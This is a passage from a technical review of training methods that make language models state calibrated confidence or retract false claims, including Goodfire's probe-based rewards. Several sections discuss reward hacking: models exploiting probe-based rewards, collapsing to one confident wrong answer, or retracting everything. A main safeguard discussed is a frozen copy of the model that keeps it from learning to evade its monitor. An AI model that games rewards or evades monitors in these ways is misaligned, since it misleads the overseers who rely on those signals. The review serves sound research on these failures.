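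The model generates the groups of answers as it trains, so it could earn the full confidence reward by giving the same wrong answer every time and saying it is sure. An and Xu guard against this with a second reward for answers that match the correct one. FISCORE is therefore another hybrid, since it uses agreement among the model's answers to determine when the model should decline and an answer key to reward correct answers.

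On ParaRel, the training domain, FISCORE scored 74.3 with Llama 3 8B and 76.6 with Qwen2.5 7B on the combined measure, below R-Tuning with both models. However, it avoided the loss of correct answers. Llama's accuracy over all questions rose from 48.8% to 59.4%, while R-Tuning reduced it to 40.5% and semantic entropy reduced it to 45.9%. The reward for correct answers probably explains much of the rise, since agreement alone doesn't teach the model new facts about the domain.

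## Training the model to say how sure it is

When a model refuses to answer, the user doesn't learn its guess or how unsure it is. Someone who asks when a bridge opened may want to hear "1955, though I'm not certain", because a probable answer gives them something to check. Several groups have therefore trained models to answer and state their confidence, in words or as a number. In the simplest version, a developer measures the model's confidence in an answer, converts the measurement into a phrase, and adds it to the target answer for fine-tuning.

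### From a probability to a phrase

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, did this with Google's Gemini 1.0. They used a small and a medium model, each in two versions: one fresh from pretraining and one that Google had trained further to follow instructions. The training data came from TriviaQA and from the unambiguous questions in AmbigQA, another question-answering set. Each question goes through five steps:

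1. The model answers four times at temperature 1.
2. The model judges each answer after seeing worked examples. The raw confidence is P(True), rescaled so that the probabilities of "True" and "False" sum to 1.
3. A statistical correction called isotonic regression adjusts the raw confidence. It compares confidence with accuracy on a separate set of graded questions (2,000 for TriviaQA and 1,000 for AmbigQA) and fits a curve that never falls as the raw confidence rises.
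4. A program looks up a phrase for the corrected confidence.
5. The program adds the phrase to the model's answer, and the result becomes the training target.

Suppose the raw confidence in "1955" is 0.9, but answers with that score turn out to be right only 70% of the time. The correction lowers the confidence to 0.7, and the target becomes "1955", followed by "probably". The phrases come from a survey in which people matched such expressions to probabilities:

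| Corrected confidence | Phrases |
|---|---|
| 100% | certain |
| 87–99% | almost certain, highly likely |
| 75–86% | very good chance, likely |
| 63–74% | I believe, probably, probable |
| 40–62% | chances are about even |
| 18–39% | I doubt, unlikely |
| 2–17% | little chance, chances are slight, improbable, highly unlikely |
| 0–1% | impossible |

The bottom rows produce odd replies in which the model gives an answer and calls it highly unlikely. Most people would say "I don't know" instead.

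The targets keep the model's own answers, including the wrong ones, so they don't teach it unfamiliar facts. Chaudhry and colleagues also tried selecting answers by correctness, which made no significant difference. They capped the number of examples for each row of the table so that common phrases would not crowd out rare ones. This left about 4,000 to 12,600 examples per model and dataset.

Calibration error was lowest when the confidence phrase followed the answer, and higher when it came before the answer or in the middle of the sentence. This is probably because a model that has already written "It is highly unlikely that" may then choose a different answer than it otherwise would have.

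Before fine-tuning, P(True) was already fairly well calibrated on TriviaQA, and its calibration was better in larger models and before instruction training. The correction made its calibration nearly perfect. After fine-tuning, Chaudhry and colleagues converted each phrase back into the average of its probability range and compared it with accuracy on new questions from the same datasets. The phrases were well calibrated in models of both sizes, with or without instruction training.

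The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions, where P(True) was poorly calibrated. A correction based on 100 graded questions did not fix this well enough, so the researchers left TruthfulQA out of the fine-tuning. The good results therefore come from ordinary trivia, and they depend on an answer key for the correction and the worked examples.

### Wording based on repeated answers

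Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, measured confidence by disagreement among repeated answers instead of P(True), and used a much wider range of wording. They took 200 questions from SimpleQA and had Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, answer each one ten times. They used DeBERTa to group the answers by meaning, which gave a confidence score from 0 to 1, and divided that range into five equal bands. The top band corresponded to a plain assertion, the next three to increasingly doubtful wording, and the bottom band to a refusal.

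For each question, GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote ten sentences for every band. For a question about the age at which the musician Ken Noda was invited to play at the White House, the sentences ranged from "exactly 20" through "likely 20" to "could have been 20". The training set included only the 40 sentences for each question's own band, for a total of 8,000 examples.

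The prompt for these sentences included the correct answer, so the target states that answer with the confidence Qwen showed on the question, even if Qwen's own answers were different. If Qwen said "1953" ten times about a bridge that opened in 1955, its confidence would be high and the target would firmly state "1955", an answer it had never given. If its ten answers were scattered, the target would suggest 1955 with some doubt. The answer key is used only to write the target, not to find the band, and it can introduce facts the model doesn't know. Gekhman's experiments suggest that training on such facts is risky, although 200 questions may be too few to do much harm.

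To test the trained model, Tao and colleagues needed a way to score how confident its wording sounded. They recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate 10,000 sentences, with five ratings per sentence. A small model trained on some of these ratings then predicted the average human rating of 1,622 other sentences. Its typical error was about 7 points out of 100, compared with about 14 for GPT-5. However, the averages hide disagreement between readers. Tao and colleagues note that 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

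The table shows the results for Qwen3 8B. Lower calibration error and higher AUROC are better.

| Source of confidence | SimpleQA, calibration error | SimpleQA, AUROC | Natural Questions, calibration error | Natural Questions, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, no special instruction | 0.778 | 0.479 | 0.440 | 0.501 |
| Wording, instruction to hedge if unsure | 0.715 | 0.663 | 0.407 | 0.565 |
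| Wording, after fine-tuning | 0.755 | 0.577 | 0.284 | 0.733 |
| Semantic uncertainty from repeated answers | 0.486 | 0.749 | 0.388 | 0.725 |

On Natural Questions, how sure the original model sounded was unrelated to whether its answer was right. After training, the model's wording separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the repeated answers used as the training signal, and it required generating only one answer. On SimpleQA, which supplied the training questions, the gain was small. The model still sounded far surer than its accuracy warranted, and telling the original model to hedge worked better.

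Part of the improvement may come from refusals. The calibration error excludes them, while the AUROC counts them as zero confidence, so a model that learned to decline more of the questions it would have gotten wrong could improve on both measures without stating its confidence any more accurately. Tao and colleagues do not report how often each version declined.

The effect of the same instruction varied widely among larger models. On SimpleQA, it cut the calibration error of Claude Sonnet 4's wording from 0.542 to 0.196 and raised its AUROC from 0.616 to 0.818. GPT-5's error hardly changed, going from 0.471 to 0.467. Studies of this kind of training therefore need a prompted model as a baseline.

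### What the Brier score rewards

Other methods use correct answers directly in the training objective. Many of them rely on the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome a, where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (q − a)²

A lower score is better. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

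The second term doesn't depend on what the model states. The first is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the model gets the lowest expected score by stating the true probability. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, stating 90% gives 0.25 and stating 100% gives 0.30. Without the squaring, the score would be the absolute difference between q and a. Stating 70% would then give 0.42 on average and stating 100% only 0.30, so the model would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

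On its own, the Brier score gives a model no reason to be right. An absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0% scores a perfect zero, while an honest 70% costs 0.21. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Damani and others, addresses this by subtracting the Brier score from the usual reward for a right answer:

reward = a − (q − a)²

The expected reward is p² − (q − p)². When the model reports its confidence honestly, q equals p and the expected reward is p², which rises with the chance of being right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average, and one with a 40% chance earns 0.16, so the model does best by choosing its most probable answer and reporting its confidence honestly.

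This reward also makes answering better than declining, if declining scores zero, because p² is positive whenever the model has any chance of being right. Under the threshold score described earlier, with a penalty of 3 for errors, an answer with a 40% chance of being right would lose 1.4 points on average, so the model should decline. Under Damani's reward, it should give the same answer and state 40% confidence.

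*ConfTuner* (2025) uses the Brier score in supervised fine-tuning. The model assigns a probability w_k to each whole number k from 0 to 100 that it could state as its confidence, and training minimises

Σ w_k (k/100 − a)²

Over many examples, this training makes the model more likely to state the confidence closest to its actual chance of being right. Someone must know which answers are correct, but they don't have to supply a target confidence.

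*SaySelf* (2024) trains a model to explain its uncertainty as well as give a confidence score. The model answers each question several times, another language model summarises where the answers disagree, and the first model learns to produce such summaries itself. Reinforcement learning then uses known answers to reward high confidence in right answers and penalise it in wrong ones. An explanation can be more useful than a number if it tells the reader which part of an answer to check.

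Krishnan and others (2024) use uncertainty-calibrated fine-tuning to adjust the probabilities behind each token, not the wording. The training loss is lower when the model has low uncertainty on tokens it predicts correctly and high uncertainty on those it gets wrong. This can make token entropy better at detecting errors, but someone who sees only the text won't benefit unless software reads the probabilities and displays a warning.

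### Faithful to the model or true to the facts

All the methods that use the Brier score are meant to match confidence to accuracy. The goal of faithful calibration is instead to match the model's stated confidence to its measured uncertainty.

Suppose the model has learned the wrong date and answers "1953" every time, although the bridge opened in 1955. If it says "1953, and I'm 100% sure", its report is perfectly faithful because its answers never vary, but its Brier score is 1, the worst possible, because the date is wrong. If it instead said "1953, but I'm only 20% sure", its Brier score would improve to 0.04, but its report would be unfaithful.

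Faithfulness is still useful because it keeps the model from confidently stating something it would contradict on the next attempt, and a developer can measure it without an answer key. But it does not reveal the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues measured, so faithful reports may flag a shrinking share of errors as models get larger.

Calibration to the truth doesn't fully solve this problem either, because it holds only on average over many answers. Chaudhry and colleagues' correction would give "1953" the same phrase as every other answer with the same raw confidence, and most of those answers might be right.

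### Rewarding a model for judging its own report

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), Liu, Caciularu and colleagues at Yale and Google Research trained Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 to give faithful confidence scores. "Metacognitive" in the title refers to monitoring one's own thinking.

They began with supervised fine-tuning on 200 questions from each of the ten tasks they later used for testing, holding out a tenth of the examples for validation. The model answered each question 21 times. The first answer became the target, with a confidence score after each sentence. To set each score, a larger model, Qwen3 32B, judged whether each of the other 20 answers agreed with the sentence (1 point), contradicted it (0) or did neither (0.5). The average of these points is the measured confidence, g.

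For the reinforcement learning, the model chose its own training questions from PopQA, a set that includes many questions about obscure people and works. It answered the questions, hedging in words where it was unsure, and rated from 0 to 100 how well its wording matched its internal confidence. The researchers kept the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest. Training on each question then proceeds as follows:

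1. The model writes 32 answers and states a confidence c for every sentence.
2. Each answer receives a reward. The main part is 12 × (1 − (c − g)²), averaged over the sentences. Smaller parts reward correctness, agreement between confidence and correctness, and the right output format.
3. The program subtracts the average reward of the 32 answers. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces each answer.
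4. The model looks at its own answer and estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely its stated confidence is to match its internal confidence. Call this estimate F_pred.
5. The program computes the actual match, F_gold, as the share of sentences in which c is within 0.10 of g.
6. The quality of the self-judgement is Z = 1 − (F_pred − F_gold)². If an answer is more faithful than average, the program multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. Other answers keep their original advantage.

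In step 4, the model judges its confidence report, not whether its answer is true. Suppose three answers all say "1955", with a measured confidence of 0.60, and consider only the faithfulness part of the reward. Answer A states 0.65, B states 0.55 and C states 0.95. A and B are equally faithful, so each has an advantage of 0.48, while C has −0.96. Now suppose the model estimates a probability of 0.9 that A's report matches the measured confidence, and 0.2 that B's does. Both reports match, so Z is 0.99 for A and 0.36 for B. This raises A's advantage to 0.96 and B's to 0.65, so training favours A over B, whereas standard reinforcement learning would treat them equally.

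The weights also determine how much the reward lowers the model's confidence in a mistake. Before step 6, the best confidence to state for a one-sentence answer is (12g + p)/13, where p is the chance that the answer is right. For "1953", with g = 1 and p = 0, this is 92%, so the part of the reward based on correct answers lowers the model's stated confidence in a false belief by only 8 points.

### What the 63% measures

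Liu and colleagues measured faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. Each answer scores 1 minus the average gap between stated and measured confidence. The program then sorts the answers by measured confidence, splits them into equal-sized groups, and gives more weight to groups that span a wider range of confidence, so that a large number of very confident answers doesn't dominate the result. A model whose stated confidence is unrelated to its measured confidence scores about 0.5. The table gives averages over the ten tasks.

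| Model | Faithfulness, original | Standard reinforcement learning | With self-judgement | Accuracy, original | Standard reinforcement learning | With self-judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 31% | 40% | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 55% | 59% | 57% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 57% | 41% | 56% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 49% | 37% | 50% |

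The reported gain of "up to 63%" is Qwen3 8B's relative gain in faithfulness, from 0.51 to 0.83, and doesn't measure how many false claims the model makes. For the other three models the gain was about 9%. Qwen3 8B stands out because standard reinforcement learning left it slightly less faithful than it was originally, so the 63% largely reflects a failed baseline. Liu and colleagues mention that standard training often produced gibberish after unfinished confidence tags. For Llama, the initial supervised fine-tuning alone raised faithfulness from 0.60 to 0.72, half of the total improvement.

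The self-judgement may not have caused the remaining gain. Multiplying by 1 + Z also gives faithful answers up to twice the weight, however the model rates them. A version with a constant multiplier would separate the two effects, but the reported variations change the formula in other ways. Some of them remove the advantage over standard reinforcement learning, which scored 0.77. Llama's score fell from 0.84 to 0.77 when Z used the plain difference instead of the square, and to 0.74 when the tolerance in step 5 was 0.05 instead of 0.10.

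Accuracy fell by no more than a percentage point in any of the four models. The new method did clearly better here than standard reinforcement learning, which lowered the accuracy of the two smaller Qwen models by 16 and 12 points. However, both methods rewarded correct answers. In a preliminary experiment with Llama on PopQA, removing that reward lowered accuracy from 39% to 27%, so faithful training may not preserve accuracy without an answer key.

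It is harder to assess how well the model's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, because Liu and colleagues report Brier scores for the measured confidence g, not for the numbers the model states. For Llama, self-judgement improved the score from 0.33 to 0.26, but standard reinforcement learning reached 0.20. Always stating 50% would give 0.25. Llama's stated confidence came to match g more closely, but g was a poor guide to whether its answers were correct.

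In a second stage, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite turns the numbers into words by rewriting each sentence with one of the hedges that people have rated at about the same level of confidence. The rewriting barely affected faithfulness, which was 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen3 8B. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 when prompted to hedge precisely, without additional training.

### Fewer false claims, or better labels?

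Training a model to state its confidence mostly labels fabrications without removing them. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the trained Llama model was asked three times who produced the film *Compliance*. It named Sophia Lin, then Magnolia Pictures, then suggested Oscilloscope Laboratories, hedging each time so a reader could tell it was guessing.

Whether hedging reduces hallucination depends on how hallucination is defined. If it means presenting a false statement as true, a false statement worded with enough doubt doesn't count. Graders often count hedged errors anyway. Tao and colleagues used grading instructions under which a wrong answer counts as wrong even if the model hedges it, so a model could hedge all its errors perfectly and its error rate would stay the same.

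The accuracy figures from Liu and colleagues come closest to a count of false claims before and after training. The share of questions without a correct answer fell from 69% to 59% for Llama and from 45% to 43% for Qwen3 8B, though these shares may include refusals as well as false claims. Standard reinforcement learning produced nearly the same result for Llama and a slightly better one for Qwen3 8B, so the improvement probably came from rewarding correct answers, which both methods did. Chaudhry and colleagues and Tao and colleagues report calibration but do not count false claims before and after training.

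Labels can still reduce the number of false claims a reader accepts. One reader of answers from the model that Chaudhry and colleagues trained could ignore everything below "likely", while another might accept answers marked "probably". Chaudhry and colleagues prefer labels to abstention because the reader keeps the information and chooses the threshold. Labels help only if they separate right answers from wrong ones. In the tests by Tao and colleagues, the fine-tuned wording separated them moderately well on Natural Questions and only a little better than chance on SimpleQA.

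It also depends on readers heeding the stated confidence. Tao and colleagues cite experiments by Kim and others (2024) and Xu and others (2025) in which how much people relied on an AI system depended on how confident it appeared. Reliable expressions of uncertainty could therefore help people make more accurate decisions, but a confidently stated misconception would also be more persuasive.

None of the three fine-tuning studies tested whether training the model made readers less likely to believe a false answer. Liu and colleagues had three graduate students compare 120 pairs of response sets from their new method and an earlier one. The students preferred the new method's hedges at least 95% of the time for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit to the context, but they rated the wording and did not have to decide whether to trust the answers.

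## Rewarding the model with a probe of its activations

A hedge warns the reader about a false claim but does not remove it. *Features as Rewards* (February 2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, trains a model to retract or correct such claims instead. Probes on the model's activations identify claims that are probably false, and other probes score how the model handles them. Those scores are the reward.

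The main result is a 58% fall in hallucinations for Google's Gemma 3 12B, but most of that fall depends on still running the probes while the model writes. Without the probes, the trained model makes 10% fewer false claims than it did before training.

### Labels from a fact-checker

To get graded examples for the probe, the researchers had Gemma answer about 21,000 prompts four times each. The prompts called for long, detailed answers on subjects such as medicine, law and biography. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, extracted the factual claims, about 65 per answer, and checked each one twice by web search. If the two checks disagreed, the claim counted as undecided. Of roughly five million claims, 65% were supported, 23% false and 12% undecided.

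The researchers then showed Gemma its false claims, told it that a grader had flagged them, and asked it to maintain, correct or retract each one. Gemma maintained 39% of them, tried to correct 48% and retracted 13%. Gemini graded the attempts, again using web search, and found that only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the false claim.

These labels trained four probes:

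- The localization probe finds the stretches of text that make a checkable claim.
- The classification probe estimates the probability that a claim is false.
- The correction probe estimates the probability that a correction fixes the error.
- The retraction probe estimates the probability that a retraction withdraws the right thing.

All four probes are more complex than the logistic regressions described earlier. The localization probe is a small network built like a language model, and the others learn which tokens to weigh most heavily. The classification probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 on claims that Gemini had already marked out.

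The method therefore still needs labels. The probes are a cheaper substitute for a fact-checker that searched the web, and they may detect more than Gemma's own doubt. A probe could learn that exact journal references are often false whichever model writes them. Tan and colleagues found that one model's activations can reveal another model's errors almost as well, which also suggests that probes may detect more than a model's own doubt.

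Goodfire suggests several reasons why a model might make a claim even if its activations show that the claim is doubtful. The model may be uncertain whether the task calls for fact or fiction, or earlier training may have rewarded fluent guesses. The mechanism that checks a fact may also have little influence on the mechanism that generates it.

### One step of training

The reinforcement learning repeats the following steps:

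1. The model in training writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the answers. The first two probes, running on the frozen copy's activations, flag claims that are false with a probability of at least 0.7.
3. For each flagged claim, the model in training writes 32 possible corrections or retractions.
4. The frozen copy, prompted to act as a judge, checks that each one is readable, specific and of the kind the model meant to write.
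5. The correction or retraction probe scores the ones that pass.
6. Training makes those that score above the average for their claim more probable.

The reward depends on the type of response:

correction: R = P(fixed)

retraction: R = 0.65 × (P(properly retracted) − λ)

The program limits both P(fixed) and the bracket to the range 0.1 to 0.95. The reward is −0.2 for unreadable text and 0 for a vague response or a supposed correction that defends the claim.

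Retractions are easier to get right than corrections, so a model could learn to retract everything. The factor of 0.65 and the adjustable term λ counteract this. λ starts at zero and rises whenever retractions exceed 40% of the total. Suppose a correction has a 0.4 chance of fixing a claim and a retraction has a 0.8 chance of being sound. With λ at zero, the expected reward is 0.40 for the correction and 0.52 for the retraction, so the model does better to retract. With λ at 0.25, the expected reward for the retraction falls to 0.36, so the model does better to attempt the correction, even though it will probably fail. How often Gemma corrects or retracts therefore depends on the researchers' 40% target as well as on what Gemma knows.

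The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training can increase its reward only by changing its text, not by changing how it represents a false claim internally. Goodfire considers this a main safeguard against a model learning to evade its monitor.

### Where the 58% comes from

When the trained system is in use, the probes monitor the answer as the model writes it. If they flag a claim, the model inserts a correction or retraction right after it, then continues. In one example, Gemma called the baseball player Babe Ruth a "12-time World Series champion", broke off with "actually, let me check that", and gave the correct number, seven.

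The table breaks down the reduction in hallucinations by source. The second column shows how much less the model hallucinates without help, the third shows how much less it hallucinates after reading its own inserted corrections, and the fourth shows the net effect of the corrections on the claims they address.

| Set-up | Model alone | Corrections left in the text | Corrections themselves | Total |
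|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, corrections inserted | 0% | 25.9% | 5.0% | 30.9% |
| Trained, corrections kept separate | 10.0% | 0% | 21.3% | 31.4% |
| Trained, corrections inserted | 10.0% | 34.7% | 11.8% | 56.6% |
| Trained, corrections inserted, best of 32 drafts | 10.0% | 35.4% | 12.5% | 58.0% |

In the detailed results, the untrained model made 17.5 false claims per answer, and the trained model made 15.8. With corrections inserted as it wrote, the trained model made 9.6. It corrected or retracted 3.1 of those but also retracted 0.9 true claims. Counting those retracted true claims as errors, the net count was 7.4, which is 58% below the untrained model's 17.5.

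The largest part of the reduction therefore comes from claims the model never went on to make. Goodfire suggests that an early correction stops later errors from building on the first one and may also make the model generally more careful. Untrained Gemma, with the same monitor and its own corrections inserted, already achieved a reduction of about 31%, more than half of the headline figure. Training added about 26 percentage points, and choosing the best of 32 drafts added one or two more.

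The reward scores only the corrections and retractions, not the original answers, so the 10% improvement in the model alone is a by-product. It is also the only part of the improvement that someone would get by using the trained model without the monitoring software.

A retracted claim, unlike one the model never makes, stays in the text, followed by the retraction. At the measured rates, an answer would contain about six retractions. Whether a retracted claim still counts as a hallucination depends on the definition, as it does for a hedged error, but someone who skims the text or copies one sentence from it may get the error without the retraction.

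### The model stops defending its claims

The researchers tested the model at intervals during training, with the corrections kept separate from the text. The table shows averages over their three training runs. The last column shows how often the model stood by a true claim that the monitor had wrongly flagged.

| Training steps | False claims per answer | Flagged false claims fixed | Flagged false claims retracted | True claims defended |
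|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 | 4% | 13% | 37% |
| 60 | 17.5 | 3% | 50% | 5% |
| 120 | 17.1 | 9% | 27% | 3% |
| 240 | 16.1 | 14% | 39% | 0.2% |
| 360 | 15.8 | 17% | 36% | 0.1% |

After 60 steps, the model handled about 53% of flagged false claims properly, almost entirely by retracting them. The share was about the same at the end of training. The later steps mostly replaced retractions with corrections, a change λ was meant to encourage. The number of false claims fell only after step 60.

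The last column shows a drawback of the training. When the monitor wrongly flagged a true claim, Gemma defended the claim more than a third of the time before training. Afterwards it almost always corrected or retracted the claim instead. Defending a claim earns no reward, and the correction and retraction probes were trained only on false claims, so nothing in the training teaches Gemma to overrule the monitor.

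This makes the monitor's accuracy important. With corrections inserted, its precision was 0.85, meaning that 85% of the claims it flagged were false. The other 15% were true, and the model wrongly corrected or withdrew about one of these per answer. The monitor's recall was 0.56, so it missed 44% of the false claims. Of the false claims the monitor caught, the model fixed 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. The model therefore successfully corrected or retracted fewer than a third of all the false claims in the text.

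In some of the mishandled cases, the model replaced one error with a worse one. Gemma invented details about *Eisner v. Macomber*, a well-known US Supreme Court case on taxing dividends, and then retracted its claim that the case existed. In about 3% of answers, a wrong retraction near the beginning disrupted the rest of the answer. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, another real case, the model said it had never heard of it, then alternated between describing the case and retracting the description.

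### Who graded the result

Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the data for the probes and also counted the false claims in the final test. Its web searches showed an improvement, which they should not have if the model had merely learned to get good scores from the probes. As with the VeriScore results described earlier, the test doesn't guard against errors that Gemini makes consistently, because the model can learn to write the kind of bad correction that Gemini accepts. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand across the labelling process but did not report how often they agreed with Gemini.

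Gemini can also count a claim as fixed when the correction is vague. In one example, the model had invented a road accident, with a date and a motorway exit, to illustrate severe blood loss. Its correction said that such cases typically result from internal bleeding or dehydration, and Gemini marked the error as fixed. In another, the model replaced a made-up study with the remark that numerous studies support the general point. Both corrections are true, but they are less informative than the specific false claims they replace. The reward partly discourages this by capping the score for a less specific correction at 0.65.

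Without inserted corrections, the trained model made fewer false claims but almost as many claims overall, with 63.4 per answer compared with 63.6 before training. False claims fell by about 1.7 per answer, so other claims rose by about 1.5. Some of those may be claims that Gemini could not judge true or false, since it left 12% of the claims in the training data undecided. Inserting corrections lowered the total to about 59 claims per answer, a small loss compared with the fall in false claims.

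General ability changed little. Gemini picked the trained model's answers over the original's in 50.9% of about 1,000 comparisons. Some of the ten standard benchmark scores rose, and only MMLU's fell by more than half a point, from 69.2% to 67.2%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so that drop is unlikely to be chance. Goodfire reports no degradation on standard benchmarks, which is slightly generous.

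### What the cheap reward costs

The main practical argument for the method is price. Over the first 300 training steps, the probes cost about $3,800 in computing time. The researchers estimate that grading the same responses with Gemini would have cost $344,064, for web searches alone:

32,768 responses per step × 300 steps × $35 per 1,000 searches = $344,064

That is a factor of 90, but it leaves out the cost of the labels needed to train the probes. Gemini checked about five million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions. If each of those requests also cost 3.5 cents, the labels cost roughly $58,000 in total. Including them would reduce the saving on a single training run to a factor of about five or six. The saving grows if a developer reuses the probes for further runs, provided they still work on the new model.

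The researchers have some evidence that the reward probes still work on the trained model's activations. They used the probes to choose among 32 drafts, first with the frozen model's activations and then with the trained model's. The model handled about 55% of flagged false claims properly in both cases, so a user needs to run only the trained model. The result also suggests that 360 steps of training had not changed how the model represents these claims enough to make the probes unreliable.

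### Training against using the signal at run time

A developer with good probes could skip the training and use the probes only to choose among drafts of the correction for each flagged claim. The researchers tested this on untrained Gemma. With a single draft, it properly handled 17% of the false claims that the monitor caught. Letting the probes choose from 32 drafts raised this to 31%, and from 256 drafts to 34%. The trained model properly handled 52% with only one draft.

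Simpler kinds of training did not work as well. Supervised fine-tuning on the graded corrections raised the share of errors fixed by only 2 to 4 points. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers rewarded the model with Gemma's own written ratings of its corrections, and it ended up hallucinating more. Those ratings were also poor at choosing drafts, reaching only 22% with 256 of them. (The comparison favours the probes, which had learned from hundreds of thousands of graded examples, while the ratings relied on a prompt.)

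Confidence can also change a model's output at run time without probes. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, present a method called USteer, which adjusts the activations directly as the model writes. (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who trained models to report faithful confidence.) At several of the upper layers, USteer works out which token the model would choose if it stopped there, and computes a confidence score:

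g = (w · z)² / |z|²

Here z is the layer's activation, rescaled as it would be before the model's output, and w is the list of weights the model uses to score that token. The score is high when the activation points in the same direction as the token's weights. USteer then moves the activation a small step in the direction that raises g. The answer can still change, presumably because the top-scoring token at an upper layer may differ from the one at the final layer, and one changed word early in a chain of reasoning affects everything after it.

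Liu and colleagues tested USteer on two small models with four sets of questions. GSM8K and AQuA contain mathematical word problems, and the other two contain common-sense questions.

| Model | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.9% | 58.5% | 34.2% | 37.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B with USteer | 54.1% | 63.3% | 36.2% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 77.7% | 68.6% | 79.9% | 54.7% |
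| Qwen2.5 3B with USteer | 79.2% | 70.7% | 81.0% | 55.1% |

Accuracy rose in all eight cases, and the time per token rose by only 2% to 6%. Some of the gains are tiny: Qwen's improvement on AQuA is one question out of 254. The method also still needs some labels, because the researchers chose the step size for each dataset using questions with known answers.

For Llama, the gain was 2.6 points over all the questions, 6.7 points over the 25% on which the model was least confident, and 14.4 points over the least confident 5%. One would expect this pattern because USteer pushes an uncertain model towards a decision. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the same push can strengthen an error when the model is confidently wrong. Unlike a retraction, USteer also gives the reader no sign of doubt.

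These figures aren't directly comparable to Goodfire's, because USteer counts a wrong answer to a reasoning question as a hallucination and its tests contain no long answers full of names and dates. Pushing a model towards the guess it already favours can't give it a fact it lacks. The 31% that untrained Gemma reached with the monitor is a better guide to what run-time methods can do about fabricated facts in long texts.

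### Good probes that made bad rewards

Goodfire's result depends on the reward probes staying informative while the model is trained to score well on them. Other experiments suggest that they may not. A model can raise a probe's score without becoming more truthful, because the probe responds to anything that correlated with correct answers in the probe's training data.

In a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tried the same probe in both roles. The task was Countdown, in which a model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. After Qwen2.5 0.5B was trained by reinforcement learning with an automatic answer checker, a linear probe on the model separated right solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.94 for Goodfire's classification probe.

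Using the probe to pick the highest-scoring of 16 solutions raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. When the model answered only the half of the problems with the highest probe scores, 98% of its answers were right. But using the same probe as the reward for further training lowered accuracy by 22 to 25 points, depending on which version of the model the training started from. Multiplying the probe's score by the answer checker's score prevented this drop, because wrong solutions then earned little or no reward, but it did not significantly raise accuracy.

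This is weak evidence about hallucination. It comes from a course project on arithmetic, and the students tested the probe as a reward only on a model with half a billion parameters. It still shows that a high AUROC before training doesn't guarantee a good reward.

A forum post reports a similar failure, but it deserves even less weight because the forum automatically rejected it under a rule against machine-written text. Its author trained Qwen3.5 4B on school mathematics. The model was less accurate when trained with an added reward based on one direction in its activations than when rewarded for correct answers alone. That direction had a correlation of 0.51 with correctness. The model scored 11 points higher when the added reward instead used the output of a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many narrower features. Each figure comes from one training run and 100 test questions.

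Sparse features do not reliably solve this problem either. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, used them to score the possible actions of a simulated robot. Actions selected this way scored well above random ones, but the robot did not succeed more often. The experiment involved no training, so the failure came from the signal itself rather than from a model learning to exploit it.

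Goodfire ran its probes on a frozen copy of the model, whereas Yeung and Ramaswamy describe their probe as reading the activations of the model in training. This may not fully explain Goodfire's better result. Yeung and Ramaswamy also report that their model exploited features of style and structure in its output, and a model could exploit the same features when a frozen copy reads the text. Other differences may matter as much. Goodfire trained its probes on far more examples, used a separate judge to reject unreadable or vague responses, and used a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. Its training was also short, and the researchers accept that further optimisation might defeat the probes. They did not remove these safeguards one at a time, so it is unclear which of them the method needs.

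No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a later paper on the subject, *Shaping & monitoring models through their internal representations*, but that paper shares four authors with *Features as Rewards*. A replication with a different fact-checker in the final test could show how much of the 58% depends on Gemini's judgement.

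## What happens when confidence itself is rewarded

Some confidence signals are fixed because training cannot change the model that produces them. Goodfire's probes, for example, run on a frozen copy of Gemma. Other signals, such as the one from Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe, move during training because every update to the model also changes how the next answers will score.

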